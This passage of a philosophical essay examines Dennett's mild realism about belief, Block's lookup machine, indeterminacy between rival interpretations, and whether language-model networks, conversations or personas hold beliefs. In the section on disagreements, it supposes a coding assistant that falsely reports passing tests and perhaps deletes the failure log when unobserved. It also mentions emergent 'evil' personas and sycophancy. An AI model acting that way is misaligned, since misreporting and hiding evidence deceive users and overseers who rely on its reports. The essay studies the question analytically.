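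Block used the example against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly. It is just as much a problem for Dennett's account of belief. Dennett had written in *True Believers* that "all there is" to being a believer is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha's opinions could predict the machine very well, so by this criterion the machine seems to share them.

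Suppose Bertha believes there is milk in the fridge. That one belief underlies her answers to questions about breakfast, shopping and the cat. In the machine, each of those answers is a separate entry, so changing one would leave the others as they were. A user could still tell the machine that the milk has gone off and get suitable replies from then on, but only because the programmers had written a separate branch for that case. The machine therefore passes a test that changes only its input, but fails one that requires a single inner state behind the related answers.

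Block did not require a believer to be built like a human. He too imagined Martians, whose behaviour resembled ours but whose minds worked on different principles, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claimed that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. His example was a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how clever he is.

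The most obvious objection to the machine is its size. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (Shieber 2015) presents a paper by Shieber that argues no memorising machine can pass such a conversational test. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is.

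In 1978, Dennett commented on an early version of the argument and proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion in the number of cases. Block thought the amendment gave him what he wanted, since it made intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. But he found it unclear whether the method must avoid the explosion altogether, which might rule out human beings, or only postpone it for long enough, which might let a trimmed version of his machine qualify.

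Replying later in *Get Real*, Dennett rejected the demand for an account that covers every logically possible case. He compared beliefs to magnets, which attract iron and also have a characteristic alignment of atoms. If physicists found something that attracted iron without that alignment, naming it would be the least of their problems, because their whole theory depends on the two going together. He said that a brain full of sawdust or jelly could not sustain beliefs, and that his theory of mind would likewise be "sunk" if he ever met a plausible believer without the necessary structure.

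Dennett added that looking up an answer can be a sign of intelligence. Navigators, for example, use tables of calculations that somebody has already done. And if Oscar Wilde had lain awake preparing witty replies to remarks nobody had yet made, the replies would still have been his. Unlike Wilde, though, Block's machine did not write its own replies. Dennett allowed that it might be hard to identify the intelligent agent behind such a table, and Block had already said that the intelligence belonged to the programmers. The comparison shows that somebody must have done the thinking, but not that the machine has beliefs.

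Dennett's reply therefore relies on the comparison with magnets. This is reasonable, but it requires him to weaken the claim in *True Believers* that predictability is all there is to belief, since that can't be true in every imaginable case. At most, predictability is a good enough test for belief in a world where nothing can be voluminously predictable without a suitable internal structure.

In *True Believers*, Dennett had already explained why a system's internal organisation matters. A simple thermostat could just as easily control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about its state makes it a belief about temperature. If an engineer gave it an eye that could recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, its internal organisation would have to be far more complicated, and it would be hard to imagine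 any other job the device could do. Dennett concluded that his criterion puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". Unlike Fodor's theory, it does not require each belief to have its own inner state.

### Useful fictions

Fictionalism is harder to separate from mild realism, because its supporters can agree with Dennett about behaviour and about the brain. They can still disagree about whether statements about beliefs are true, and a dispute over centres of gravity illustrates this. Smith, as Dennett quotes him, said it was false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points, though close enough to the truth for many calculations. He thought Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity therefore failed on Dennett's own terms, since Dennett did not regard belief talk as a rough version of something that physics could say more accurately.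 Dretske agreed that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but pointed out that the sum of those pulls acts through a point. A statement about a centre of gravity is true if it is about that sum.

Smith and Dretske agree about the forces but disagree about what someone who mentions a centre of gravity has claimed. Fictionalists disagree with Dennett about belief in much the same way. The fictionalist Toon argues in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) that people picture the mind as an inner world and model its contents on things in the outer one, especially spoken and written language. On his account, when we say that someone believes the shop is shut, we treat her as if she carried a note to that effect in her head. A listener can learn a good deal about her from the remark even if there is no such note.

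Dennett holds that she literally believes the shop is shut, provided the pattern is there. Toon thinks the remark's literal meaning includes the inner note, so he denies that the pattern is enough to make it literally true. He can still agree that the pattern is objective and that a speaker who gets it wrong has made a mistake. They also differ about causes. Dennett can say without qualification that her belief kept her at home, whereas Toon has to say this as part of the metaphor or else describe how she is disposed to behave.

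The choice between them depends on what people mean when they talk about belief, and the evidence is mixed. People ascribed beliefs long before they knew anything about brains, and they ascribe them to dogs without asking how dogs store information. But many people who hear about Block's machine conclude that it doesn't believe anything it prints, which is easier to explain if they already assumed that belief depends partly on internal workings. Dennett himself acknowledged the appeal of the idea that believing there is milk in the fridge must consist in having a particular brain state.

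### Three questions for each position

The example of the coding assistant that keeps using npm makes the differences easier to see. Someone might predict its commands by saying that it thinks the project uses npm, even though it is only copying a template. It might work all night with nobody there to ascribe beliefs to it. Or engineers might look inside it and find no state that matches the belief.

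| Position | Can an ascription be useful but false? | Can it be true if nobody makes it? | Can it be true without a matching inner state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full realism (Fodor) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Davidson's realism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild realism (Dennett) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rorty's view | Only by the interpreters' own standards | No | Yes |
| Instrumentalism | Truth is not the standard | Truth is not the standard | Truth is not the standard |
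| Fictionalism, words taken literally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fictionalism, what the speaker means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eliminativism (Churchland) | Yes, always | No | No |

In the template case, a mild realist considers the remark useful but false. An instrumentalist would say only that "it copies the template" is the better tool. The mild realist also thinks the assistant can have the belief during the night, when no one is observing it. As Dennett put it, people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about how well it would work "are perfectly objective".

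In the two rows for fictionalism, a fictionalist of Toon's kind agrees with Fodor about what words like "belief" mean and with Dennett about what must be true for a speaker to use them well. Soft instrumentalism, which treats beliefs as real in the way the equator is, also gives Dennett's answers, which is one reason philosophers have found him so hard to classify.

Dennett refused to call his view either realism or instrumentalism, and he knew that some critics saw this middle position as what he called, in *Real Patterns*, a "desperate dodge of ontological responsibility". Georges Rey, who shares much of Fodor's outlook, called it "superficialism". In *Get Real*, Dennett accepted the name and called Rey's own view "hysterical realism". He also argued there that belief ascriptions are so idealised that it is often impossible to say which of them fits best. He compared borderline believers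 to a radio tuner altered to receive only one station, or two at once, where an engineer doesn't mind if nobody can say whether it is still an FM tuner.

Dennett has a definite answer to each question in the table, so the charge of evasion is unfair there. It is fairer for Block's machine, because he did not say whether the machine would have beliefs. He did explain why he did not expect to meet such a machine, and he admitted that a believer without the right structure would wreck his theory.

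## What happens when two good interpretations of one system disagree?

In *True Believers*, Dennett's test for whether a system has a belief is whether the belief occurs in "the best (most predictive) interpretation" of that system, as quoted in Byrne's *Interpretivism* (1998). The test gives no clear answer if two interpretations tie for best. Dennett considered that possibility in *Real Patterns*, and his conclusion makes his view harder to distinguish from instrumentalism.

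### Brown and Jones on Ella

Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, the two gamblers who bet on dots, betting instead on what a woman called Ella will do. Each has worked out a set of beliefs, desires and intentions that makes sense of her behaviour. The two sets are broadly similar, but they differ in places because the gamblers simplify her in different ways.

Brown and Jones sometimes make the same prediction about Ella, which may be right or wrong. If it is wrong, both treat the error as noise they had allowed for. When their predictions differ, either may be right, or both may be wrong, since Ella often has more than two options. Dennett supposed that both do well over the long run and that there is no pattern in who is right that either could use to improve his interpretation. If Brown were usually right about Ella's work and Jones about her family, anyone could combine the two interpretations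 into a third that predicted better than either.

Brown then predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Brown wins the bet, but Dennett denied that this would necessarily show Brown's interpretation to be the better one. Jones can treat the death as noise. Dennett thought this no more ad hoc than Brown treating his own errors as noise when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster.

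Dennett thought that evidence could make an interpretation untenable. For example, an interpretation is hopeless if it has to claim that some fantasy led Ella to mistake the bullets in the gun for chocolates wrapped in foil. Dennett also agreed that a close look at Ella's last moments would favour Brown's interpretation, and that enough detail might have revealed the outcome earlier. But anyone who examined her that closely would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Brown and Jones had both chosen to ignore such details to make prediction easier.

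Dennett concluded that there can be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in one person's behaviour, and that there need be no deeper fact that settles which one describes her real beliefs. Brown and Jones, the two interpreters in his example, would disagree about which parts of her behaviour were pattern and which were noise. An observer would have to choose between their interpretations on practical grounds.

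Suicide is not the best example here, because a suicide, unlike a wrong dot, is often more than a single event. If Ella had spent weeks putting her affairs in order and writing letters, Jones would probably have mispredicted much of that too, and his record would no longer be as good as Brown's. He can treat her death as noise only if it was sudden or if his interpretation explains the preparations in some other way. But Dennett's general claim requires only that the interpretations differ on some question about Ella's attitudes and that no evidence favours either one.

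### Rabbits and thermometers

Dennett and Davidson both took the idea of such ties from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who had argued for it in the case of translation. In Quine's example, as presented in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when another rabbit appears and again when an owl does. A second linguist translates the word as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". This translation passes every test the first one passes, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached parts of a rabbit.

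Quine held that the physical facts settle whatever facts there are about a subject. For example, the average kinetic energy of molecules settles the facts about temperature. For translation, the relevant physical facts are about what speakers are disposed to say and accept. Since these fit both translations, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is correct, rather than a fact that is hard to discover. Philosophers call this indeterminacy.

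Davidson agreed that interpretation is indeterminate, but he thought this was harmless. Water can be said to freeze at 32 degrees Fahrenheit or at 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody infers that temperature is unreal. Davidson made the same point about numbers that measure how much a person values things. If 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent the values of three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13. Multiplying by 15 and subtracting 32 turns the first set into the second, and the middle option stays halfway between the other two.

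He thought that words could be reinterpreted in a similar way. One interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to be true of Italian cities. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Both count "Rome is a city in Italy" as true, and they agree on whether every other sentence is true, as long as each interpreter sticks to one scheme.

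Dennett called the comparison with temperature scales a flawed analogy. People who use thermometers with different scales never reach conflicting forecasts from them about whether a pond will freeze. But Brown and Jones make conflicting forecasts about Ella, and no formula converts one man's interpretation into the other's. Dennett was right about Brown and Jones, although the analogy does fit the two interpreters of "Rome".

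One of Davidson's own examples is harder to classify. A speaker calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter could say that she means green by "blue" and correctly believes that emeralds are green, or that she means blue and wrongly believes that emeralds are blue. Both interpretations predict that she will say "blue" when she sees an emerald, but only the second implies that she has made a mistake. More evidence would often settle which is right. If she puts emeralds with grass when she sorts things by colour and calls both "blue", she probably uses the word to mean green. But Davidson held that in the end there is no fact about which interpretation is correct.

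Dennett mentioned a similar case in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. Two people correctly predict everything a machine will do, but they interpret it as two different computers. Both think it occasionally makes errors, though they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett held that the question of which computer it really is has no answer. Better prediction can't settle such disagreements, because the predictions are already perfect.

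*Measuring the Mental* defends the comparison with measurement and traces much of the indeterminacy of meaning to indeterminacy in what counts as rational. For example, an interpreter can often attribute more accurate but less consistent beliefs to a speaker, and it is unclear how much consistency to give up for a given gain in accuracy.

### Disagreements of other kinds

Many disagreements about what a system believes or wants are much easier to resolve than these. Suppose a coding assistant reports that the tests passed when they failed. One engineer says it lied, while another says the report was a trained reflex, because developers had rewarded reports of success. The first engineer is using the intentional stance and the second the design stance, so they may both be right.

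The two interpretations really disagree only if one of them says that the report was *just* a reflex. *Making the “stance” explicit*, an online essay, discusses the similar remark that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, "is just a text predictor". The essay accepts that developers built the model to predict text, but objects to the suggestion that no other way of understanding it is worth trying. It also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a system trained with rewards must have reward as its goal, or any goal at all. The essay finds it useful to ascribe beliefs to models trained only to continue text, but sees little gain in ascribing goals to them. For example, saying that such a model "wants" to minimise its prediction error adds nothing to the description of how it was trained.

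The engineers can test their descriptions. If the report was only a reflex, the assistant should report success just as readily when the user can see the test results. If it reports success only when the user can't check, or deletes the log that shows the failure, a reflex no longer explains what it does. This alone would not show that the assistant lied, because that also depends on what lying requires.

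People can also agree about the facts but act differently because mistakes would cost them different amounts. Their decisions are then not evidence about what the assistant believed. Suppose two teams think there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant's report is false, and rerunning the tests costs either team £10. If an undetected failure would cost one team £1,000, its expected loss from not checking is £50, so it should rerun the tests. If a failure would cost the other team only £100, its expected loss is £5, so it should not.

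The same is true of Ella. A friend who has heard both predictions should go and see her, because wrongly trusting Jones would be much worse than wrongly trusting Brown. This is a good reason to act as if Brown were right, but it is not evidence that he is.

### Does mild realism collapse into instrumentalism?

A critic can use Ella's case to argue that Dennett has no middle position to defend:

1. Two interpretations of a system can be equally simple and equally accurate but ascribe different attitudes to it, with no further fact to make one of them true.
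2. An observer can then choose between them only by asking which better suits the observer's purposes.
3. If only an observer's purposes can decide which attitudes to ascribe, the standard for ascribing attitudes is usefulness and not truth.
4. Instrumentalism is the view that the standard for ascribing attitudes is usefulness and not truth.
5. Therefore, mild realism is a form of instrumentalism.

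Piers Rawling draws a similar parallel between instrumentalism and Davidson's view. In the instrumentalism he describes, observations do not determine which theory is correct, and some statements are neither true nor false. Davidson likewise says that many interpretations fit a person's behaviour and that behaviour determines all there is to meaning.

The obvious weakness of the collapse argument is that its first three premises are about ties, while its conclusion is about every ascription. Nobody has to consult their purposes to decide whether Ella believes that she has a name. A critic might answer that an equally good rival could turn up for any interpretation, but that is not a reason to think one has. Dennett has said different things about how often ties happen. He wrote in 2018, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there can always be "a tie for first" between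 two interpretations, but elsewhere he called such ties most improbable.

Even if the argument works only for ties, Dennett needs to say something about them. Ella can't both intend and not intend to kill herself. Saying that both patterns are real doesn't help, because a description can capture a real pattern and still be wrong in particular cases. The description "bar code", for example, is wrong about a quarter of the dots in frame A. So we still need to know whether it is true, false or neither that Ella had the intention.

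### Counting only what the interpretations share

One answer is that an ascription is true if every admissible interpretation includes it and false if none does. If only some do, there is no fact about it. An interpretation is admissible if no rival is both simpler and more predictively accurate. If Brown and Jones have the only admissible interpretations of Ella, and both say that she likes to talk about football on Mondays, then she does, whichever interpretation an observer finds more useful. Byrne describes an ideal interpreter who would similarly conclude, in disputed cases, that the person "indeterminately" believes the thing in question. This answer rejects the third premise, because truth depends on what the admissible interpretations have in common, and usefulness matters only for choosing which one to work with.

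The definition needs a further condition. An interpretation that ascribes no attitudes is extremely simple, so no rival is both simpler and more accurate. If it were admissible, no ascription would be true, because no ascription would appear in every admissible interpretation. One way to exclude it is to combine simplicity and accuracy into a single score, such as the number of bits needed to record the system's behaviour, as with Dennett's dots.

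Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, equally often yes and no, so that recording them without an interpretation takes 1,000 bits. One interpretation takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about 10 per cent of the choices. Recording its errors takes about 469 bits with the best code, for a total of about 489. A rival interpretation is wrong about only 8 per cent of the choices but takes 120 bits to state, for a total of about 522, so the simpler interpretation gives the shorter description. But the rival saves about a fifteenth of a bit on every choice, so after about 1,500 choices its description becomes the shorter one. Some disputes will therefore end if the observers wait for more data.

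More data will not help us choose between two interpretations if each takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about 10 per cent of the choices, with no pattern in which one is right when they disagree. Suppose they are never wrong about the same choice. Out of 1,000 choices, they then disagree about 200, and each is right in half of those cases. An observer who knows both can trust them when they agree and toss a coin when they don't. Stating both interpretations takes 40 bits, and recording what the system did in the disputed cases takes another 200. The other 800 choices need no further bits, so the total is only about 240.

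| Description | Bits for 1,000 choices | Bits for 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretation | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 bits long, 10% wrong | 489 | 4,710 |
| 120 bits long, 8% wrong | 522 | 4,142 |
| Two 20-bit rivals combined | 240 | 2,040 |

An observer who combines the rivals will make about 100 wrong predictions per 1,000 choices, just as each rival does, but will know beforehand which 200 predictions are unreliable. The assumption that the rivals never make the same mistake is unrealistic, but the result does not depend on it. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on ten choices, and the combined description would still need only about 298 bits. What the two interpretations share is therefore a stronger pattern, by Dennett's measure, than either of them.

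However, the combined description does not describe a single rational agent. The pattern Dennett had in mind was what Anscombe called an order in a person's reasons, and a coin toss is not a reason. Interpreters can also agree about what someone will do but not why. Brown might think that Ella applies for jobs abroad because she feels abandoned by her friends, while Jones thinks that she is ambitious. The combined description predicts the applications but gives no reason for them. The saving in bits measures how far the interpretations agree about Ella's behaviour, and they may agree about far fewer of her beliefs. A mild realist can still keep the attitudes that both interpretations ascribe. Ella should have many of these, since Dennett said that Brown and Jones agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires.

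Admissible interpretations may agree on much less if they include strange ones. The philosopher Robbie Williams discusses this problem in *the nature of representation interview* (2015). Suppose that people's beliefs and desires have whatever content makes their actions rational given their evidence. Arguments for indeterminacy are meant to show that "wild and crazy" interpretations can satisfy this condition as well as sensible ones. If all these interpretations are admissible, there may be no belief that they all ascribe to Ella.

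Strange interpretations usually take longer to state, but excluding them for that reason is questionable because the length of a description depends on the language. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain time and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. "Grue" takes longer to explain than "green" in English, but the reverse is true in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen". Until the specified time, no observation can show whether someone who calls emeralds "green" means green or grue.

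The American philosopher David Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language anyone uses, and that a good interpretation favours the natural ones. Green things, for example, resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. He also proposed six conditions for interpreting someone, including that the person's attitudes give good reasons for their actions and that the person mostly asserts what they think is very probably true. Lewis did not expect radically different interpretations to satisfy all six perfectly. If some did, he said, it would show only that we had not yet found all the conditions. This makes his claim very difficult to test, because any counterexample can be treated as a sign that a condition is missing. He accepted milder indeterminacy, and was suspicious of any method that was supposed to settle whether "gavagai" applies to whole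 rabbits or to brief stages in their lives.

Other philosophers have proposed different rules for choosing the correct interpretation. Siantonas (2023), for example, argues for the interpretation on which the agent is best disposed to know things. Such rules might break the tie between Brown and Jones, but one might favor Brown and another Jones. Anyone who uses such a rule has to explain why it reveals what Ella really believes, and the explanation can't just be that the rule is useful.

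### Making truth relative to a pattern

Another way to avoid the contradiction about Ella is to say that she has the intention relative to Brown's pattern but not relative to Jones's, just as a seated passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage but moving relative to the track. Both ascriptions are then true, so truth can still be the standard for ascribing attitudes.

The comparison with the train is not very close. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one description of the passenger into the other, just as one can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, but there is no such conversion between Brown's interpretation and Jones's. The two men also make conflicting predictions about whether Ella will kill herself, and relativity does not make both predictions true.

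Dennett had earlier distanced himself from relativism. Byrne notes that in *True Believers* Dennett described a view on which having a particular belief is like having style or talent, and said that he did not hold it. He thought this view would make belief relative to the interpreter. A relativist could reply that what follows from Brown's interpretation and how well it predicts Ella are both objective matters. That is true, but an instrumentalist would agree, and it doesn't tell Ella's friend what she intends.

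### Looking for facts that break the tie

A full realist would deny the first premise of the collapse argument and look inside Ella for the fact that decides between the two interpretations. Dennett's argument allows for this, because he said deep ties are possible if Fodor's inner sentences do not explain the pattern in her behaviour. If Ella's brain contained such sentences, one of them might settle whether she had the intention.

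Interpretations can also tie in simple, everyday cases. In an example of Byrne's, you are walking alone through a forest and notice a rabbit sitting still in the grass. You think "Lo, a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it and soon forget about it. An observer who saw everything you did could not tell whether you had noticed the rabbit. But you did believe it was there, and if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later and been in a helpful mood, you would have said so.

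Byrne uses the example against the view that people believe whatever an ideal observer of their behaviour would conclude they believe. He argues that the observer would have to know what people would have done in situations that never arose, which ordinary interpreters cannot know. This is a serious objection to defining belief by an interpreter's verdict. But a mild realist could say that the pattern itself includes what people would have done, whether or not anyone can find out. Even if Brown and Jones have equally good records so far, one interpretation might then be better because it is more often right about what Ella would have done in other circumstances.

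Engineers can collect much more evidence of this kind about software than anyone could about Ella. They can repeatedly restore a saved copy of a coding assistant, change one file in the project and see what the assistant does. They can also record what happens inside it. Suppose two interpretations predict the assistant's commands equally well, but one also helps predict how its activations change when someone edits the configuration file. A mild realist can count this as further predictive success for that interpretation.

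But measurements of a brain or a network can favour one interpretation only if something connects them to the attitudes in dispute. Byrne remarks that even if a light bulb in your brain, marked "rabbit", came on when you saw a rabbit, an interpreter might not be able to tell what you believed. The interpreter would first have to find out how the bulb was related to the rest of your thinking and behaviour. Every further measurement may also fit both interpretations equally well, in which case the tie would be real. A proof that two goals lead to the same behaviour would not settle whether measurements inside the system could distinguish them.

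### Accepting the conclusion

Dennett could also accept the collapse argument for ties. He would then be an instrumentalist about whether Ella intends to kill herself and remain a realist about whether she likes to talk about football.

Instrumentalism is quite close to the view that only shared ascriptions are true. On both views, no fact settles the disputed cases, and an observer may use whichever interpretation is more convenient. The views differ on what the observer may assert. If only the ascriptions shared by all admissible interpretations are true, Brown may bet that Ella will kill herself, but he should not say that she intends to. An instrumentalist would let him say it if that was useful.

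The first of these is the better position for a mild realist, because it lets an observer use an interpretation without claiming that everything in it is true. It also has a drawback, which Dennett acknowledged when he wrote that two reliable interpretations could disagree "on crucial cases". There might be facts about what Ella likes to eat and talk about, but no fact about whether she wants to go on living.

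## Do language models show stable enough patterns to have beliefs?

An interpreter of a language model first has to decide what has the beliefs. Brown and Jones didn't face this problem, because although they disagreed about what Ella wanted, they both knew who Ella was. But one trained network may be helping thousands of programmers at once, and "it thinks the project uses npm" may fit what the network does in one conversation but not in the next.

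### The network, the conversation and the character

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues against the obvious view that people are talking to the trained network. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) summarises his three reasons. First, a network, meaning a set of weights and rules for combining them, is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever people are talking to seems to take in what they tell it. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it.

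The hardware is no better a candidate for what has the beliefs, because a company may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on several conversations at once. According to Beckmann and Butlin, philosophers tend to favour the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Because a service may switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers a slightly larger unit, the "thread", which includes every model that takes over the conversation.

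Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view in "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide" (2025) by asking what an interpreter can predict. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour follows from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and try not to divide the system more finely than necessary. They agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole fails this test.

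Dennett's way of counting bits shows how ascribing beliefs within single conversations can capture a pattern that ascribing them to the whole network misses. Suppose a coding assistant has 1,000 conversations, half about npm projects and half about Yarn projects, and makes 20 choices between the two tools in each. Someone who ascribes one belief about the right tool to the network will be wrong half the time, and recording the choices will still take 20 bits per conversation. Someone who interprets each conversation separately can use one bit to state which tool the assistant thinks the project uses. If that predicts 95 per cent of the choices, recording the exceptions takes about 5.7 bits, for a total of 6.7 bits per conversation.

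But if the assistant relies on the belief that Paris is the capital of France in every conversation, an interpreter does better to ascribe it once to the network than to repeat it for each conversation. So a network can have some stable beliefs even if no single set of beliefs and desires fits everything it does.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a chatbot's user is talking to anything with a mind that lasts through the conversation. He argues that each step is a separate event, connected to the others by little more than the transcript, and he calls the appearance of a lasting partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes along the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) after 100 earlier ones, it draws on 64,000 separate links to them,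 each carrying 128 numbers. These links add less than the figure suggests, because the same network could recompute all those numbers from the transcript. But a mild realist doesn't need a rich inner connection, and can say that a belief lasted from the assistant's third reply to its thirtieth if what it learned in the third predicts what it does in the thirtieth.

Research on personas suggests two more candidates for having beliefs: a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona, or the same persona wherever the model adopts it. Beckmann and Butlin discuss cases in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, took on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to such changes of character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects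 that researchers can find a way to control a trait such as sycophancy without finding the boundaries of a single mind. That seems right. A persona vector gives an interpreter a reason to expect a pattern in behaviour, but the interpreter still has to check that the pattern is there.

| What the beliefs belong to | Example of a pattern | Example of noise |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It treats Paris as the capital of France in every conversation | It uses npm in some projects and Yarn in others |
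| One conversation | It keeps using npm until it reads the configuration file | It uses Yarn once for no apparent reason |
| A persona | A pirate character says that the Earth is flat whenever it appears | The character forgets its opinion in one reply |

If a user asks the pirate to go back to being a helpful assistant, the assistant will say that the Earth is round. Someone who treats the whole conversation as coming from a single believer has to say that this believer changed its mind without any new evidence. It is simpler to attribute beliefs to each persona and say that the two characters held different opinions throughout.

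### Why a character in a game doesn't get its own mind

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use Dennett's real patterns to argue that such characters have beliefs. They begin with an apparent counterexample in which Roberta and Callum play Dungeons and Dragons, a role-playing game, as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next remark from her wish to keep order at court, but not from Roberta's neurons. By Dennett's standard, the Queen therefore seems to have a mind.

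Keeling and Street think the Queen doesn't have beliefs and desires of her own, because an interpreter can do just as well with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, as with four. Roberta wants to keep the game going and knows what the Queen is like, which explains everything the Queen says. It also explains what happens when Roberta gets the character wrong and Callum stops the game to complain, which the Queen's own beliefs and desires couldn't explain.

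If the network played the assistant the way Roberta plays the Queen, the assistant would have no beliefs of its own either. But Keeling and Street think the character has no player behind it. Several networks may contribute to one conversation, and Keeling and Street cite evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, models trained as assistants behave much like models that have only learned to continue text. An observer can predict the network's behavior from what its developers trained it to do, but can't replace the character's beliefs and desires with a coherent set belonging to the network.

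This is a good argument about which description is simpler, but it depends on future findings about networks. If a network turned out to pursue the same aims under every persona, the comparison with Roberta would fit after all. Keeling and Street also say that a character arises from the interplay between a model and a user, each trying to predict the other. It is hard to fit a coding assistant that works through the night without a user into this account, since the pattern in its commands is just as useful then. It seems better to attribute the beliefs to the character wherever it acts, even when no one is talking to it.

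### Shanahan on the word "belief"

In 2022, Shanahan urged caution in applying words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" to language models. He wrote that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Many readers took this to mean that a system built on next-word prediction could never have beliefs.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he had not meant this. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he asks how people should use a word, and he dislikes claims about what a thing really is. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model where it would be for a person who said the same thing.

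His reason is that people learned to use the word for creatures that act and find things out. He imagines asking someone whether a pot is full of water. The person goes over, looks inside and reports back, perhaps after changing their mind. A bare network does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, so Shanahan thinks it misleading to speak of its beliefs, though he accepts that it encodes knowledge. A chatbot at least behaves, and he finds it natural to say loosely that it "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", but it can't go and look at the pot. Less caution is needed with systems that take in images, less still with those that fetch web pages or run code, and least with those that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

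On this scale, the coding assistant ranks well above a chatbot. It can't look into a pot, but it can open the configuration file and discover that the project uses Yarn. This is very close to the situation in which Shanahan thinks the word was originally used, so by his standard the programmer's remark needs fewer caveats than it would about a system that only talked.

Shanahan and a mild realist may still disagree about a chatbot that can only read and write. If a user tells it that the pot is empty, it can revise its advice about making tea. All its evidence is second-hand, as is most of what people know about the French Revolution. Shanahan's argument is a reason to expect such a system to have fewer beliefs about nearby objects, but it gives a mild realist no reason to deny that the system has other beliefs, provided they predict what it says.

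### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) look for behaviour that is hard to explain without beliefs and intentions. The opposing view, which they call "bibliotechnism", is that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, that pass on what people have written and add nothing of their own. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare only because the person who wrote the page was writing about him, and bibliotechnists would say the same of a model's output.

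Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view. A model often writes sentences that nobody has written before, but the words in them come from human texts. The model's output also depends on whether those texts make sense, since it would write gibberish if developers trained it on gibberish. They think this is enough for a new sentence to inherit its meaning from old ones.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the task required a name that no text in the training data had used for him. In another version, the model draws a picture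 with typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until it drew them.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four kinds of people whose intentions might give the name its meaning. They expect models trained without human ratings to manage the task too, so the people who rate a model's answers can't be the source. The developers' intentions are a poor explanation because another team might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user's intentions may not explain it either, because the user might have produced the prompt by a random process. The reader seems the best candidate, but a reader can also find "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in marks the wind made in sand, and those marks mean nothing.

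If models have intentions, the puzzle is solved. On a standard theory of names, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for somebody, and the model would have done the same. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the example is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who takes interpretationism seriously.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what models write has no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that the outputs can be true or false because of what the models' designers intended.

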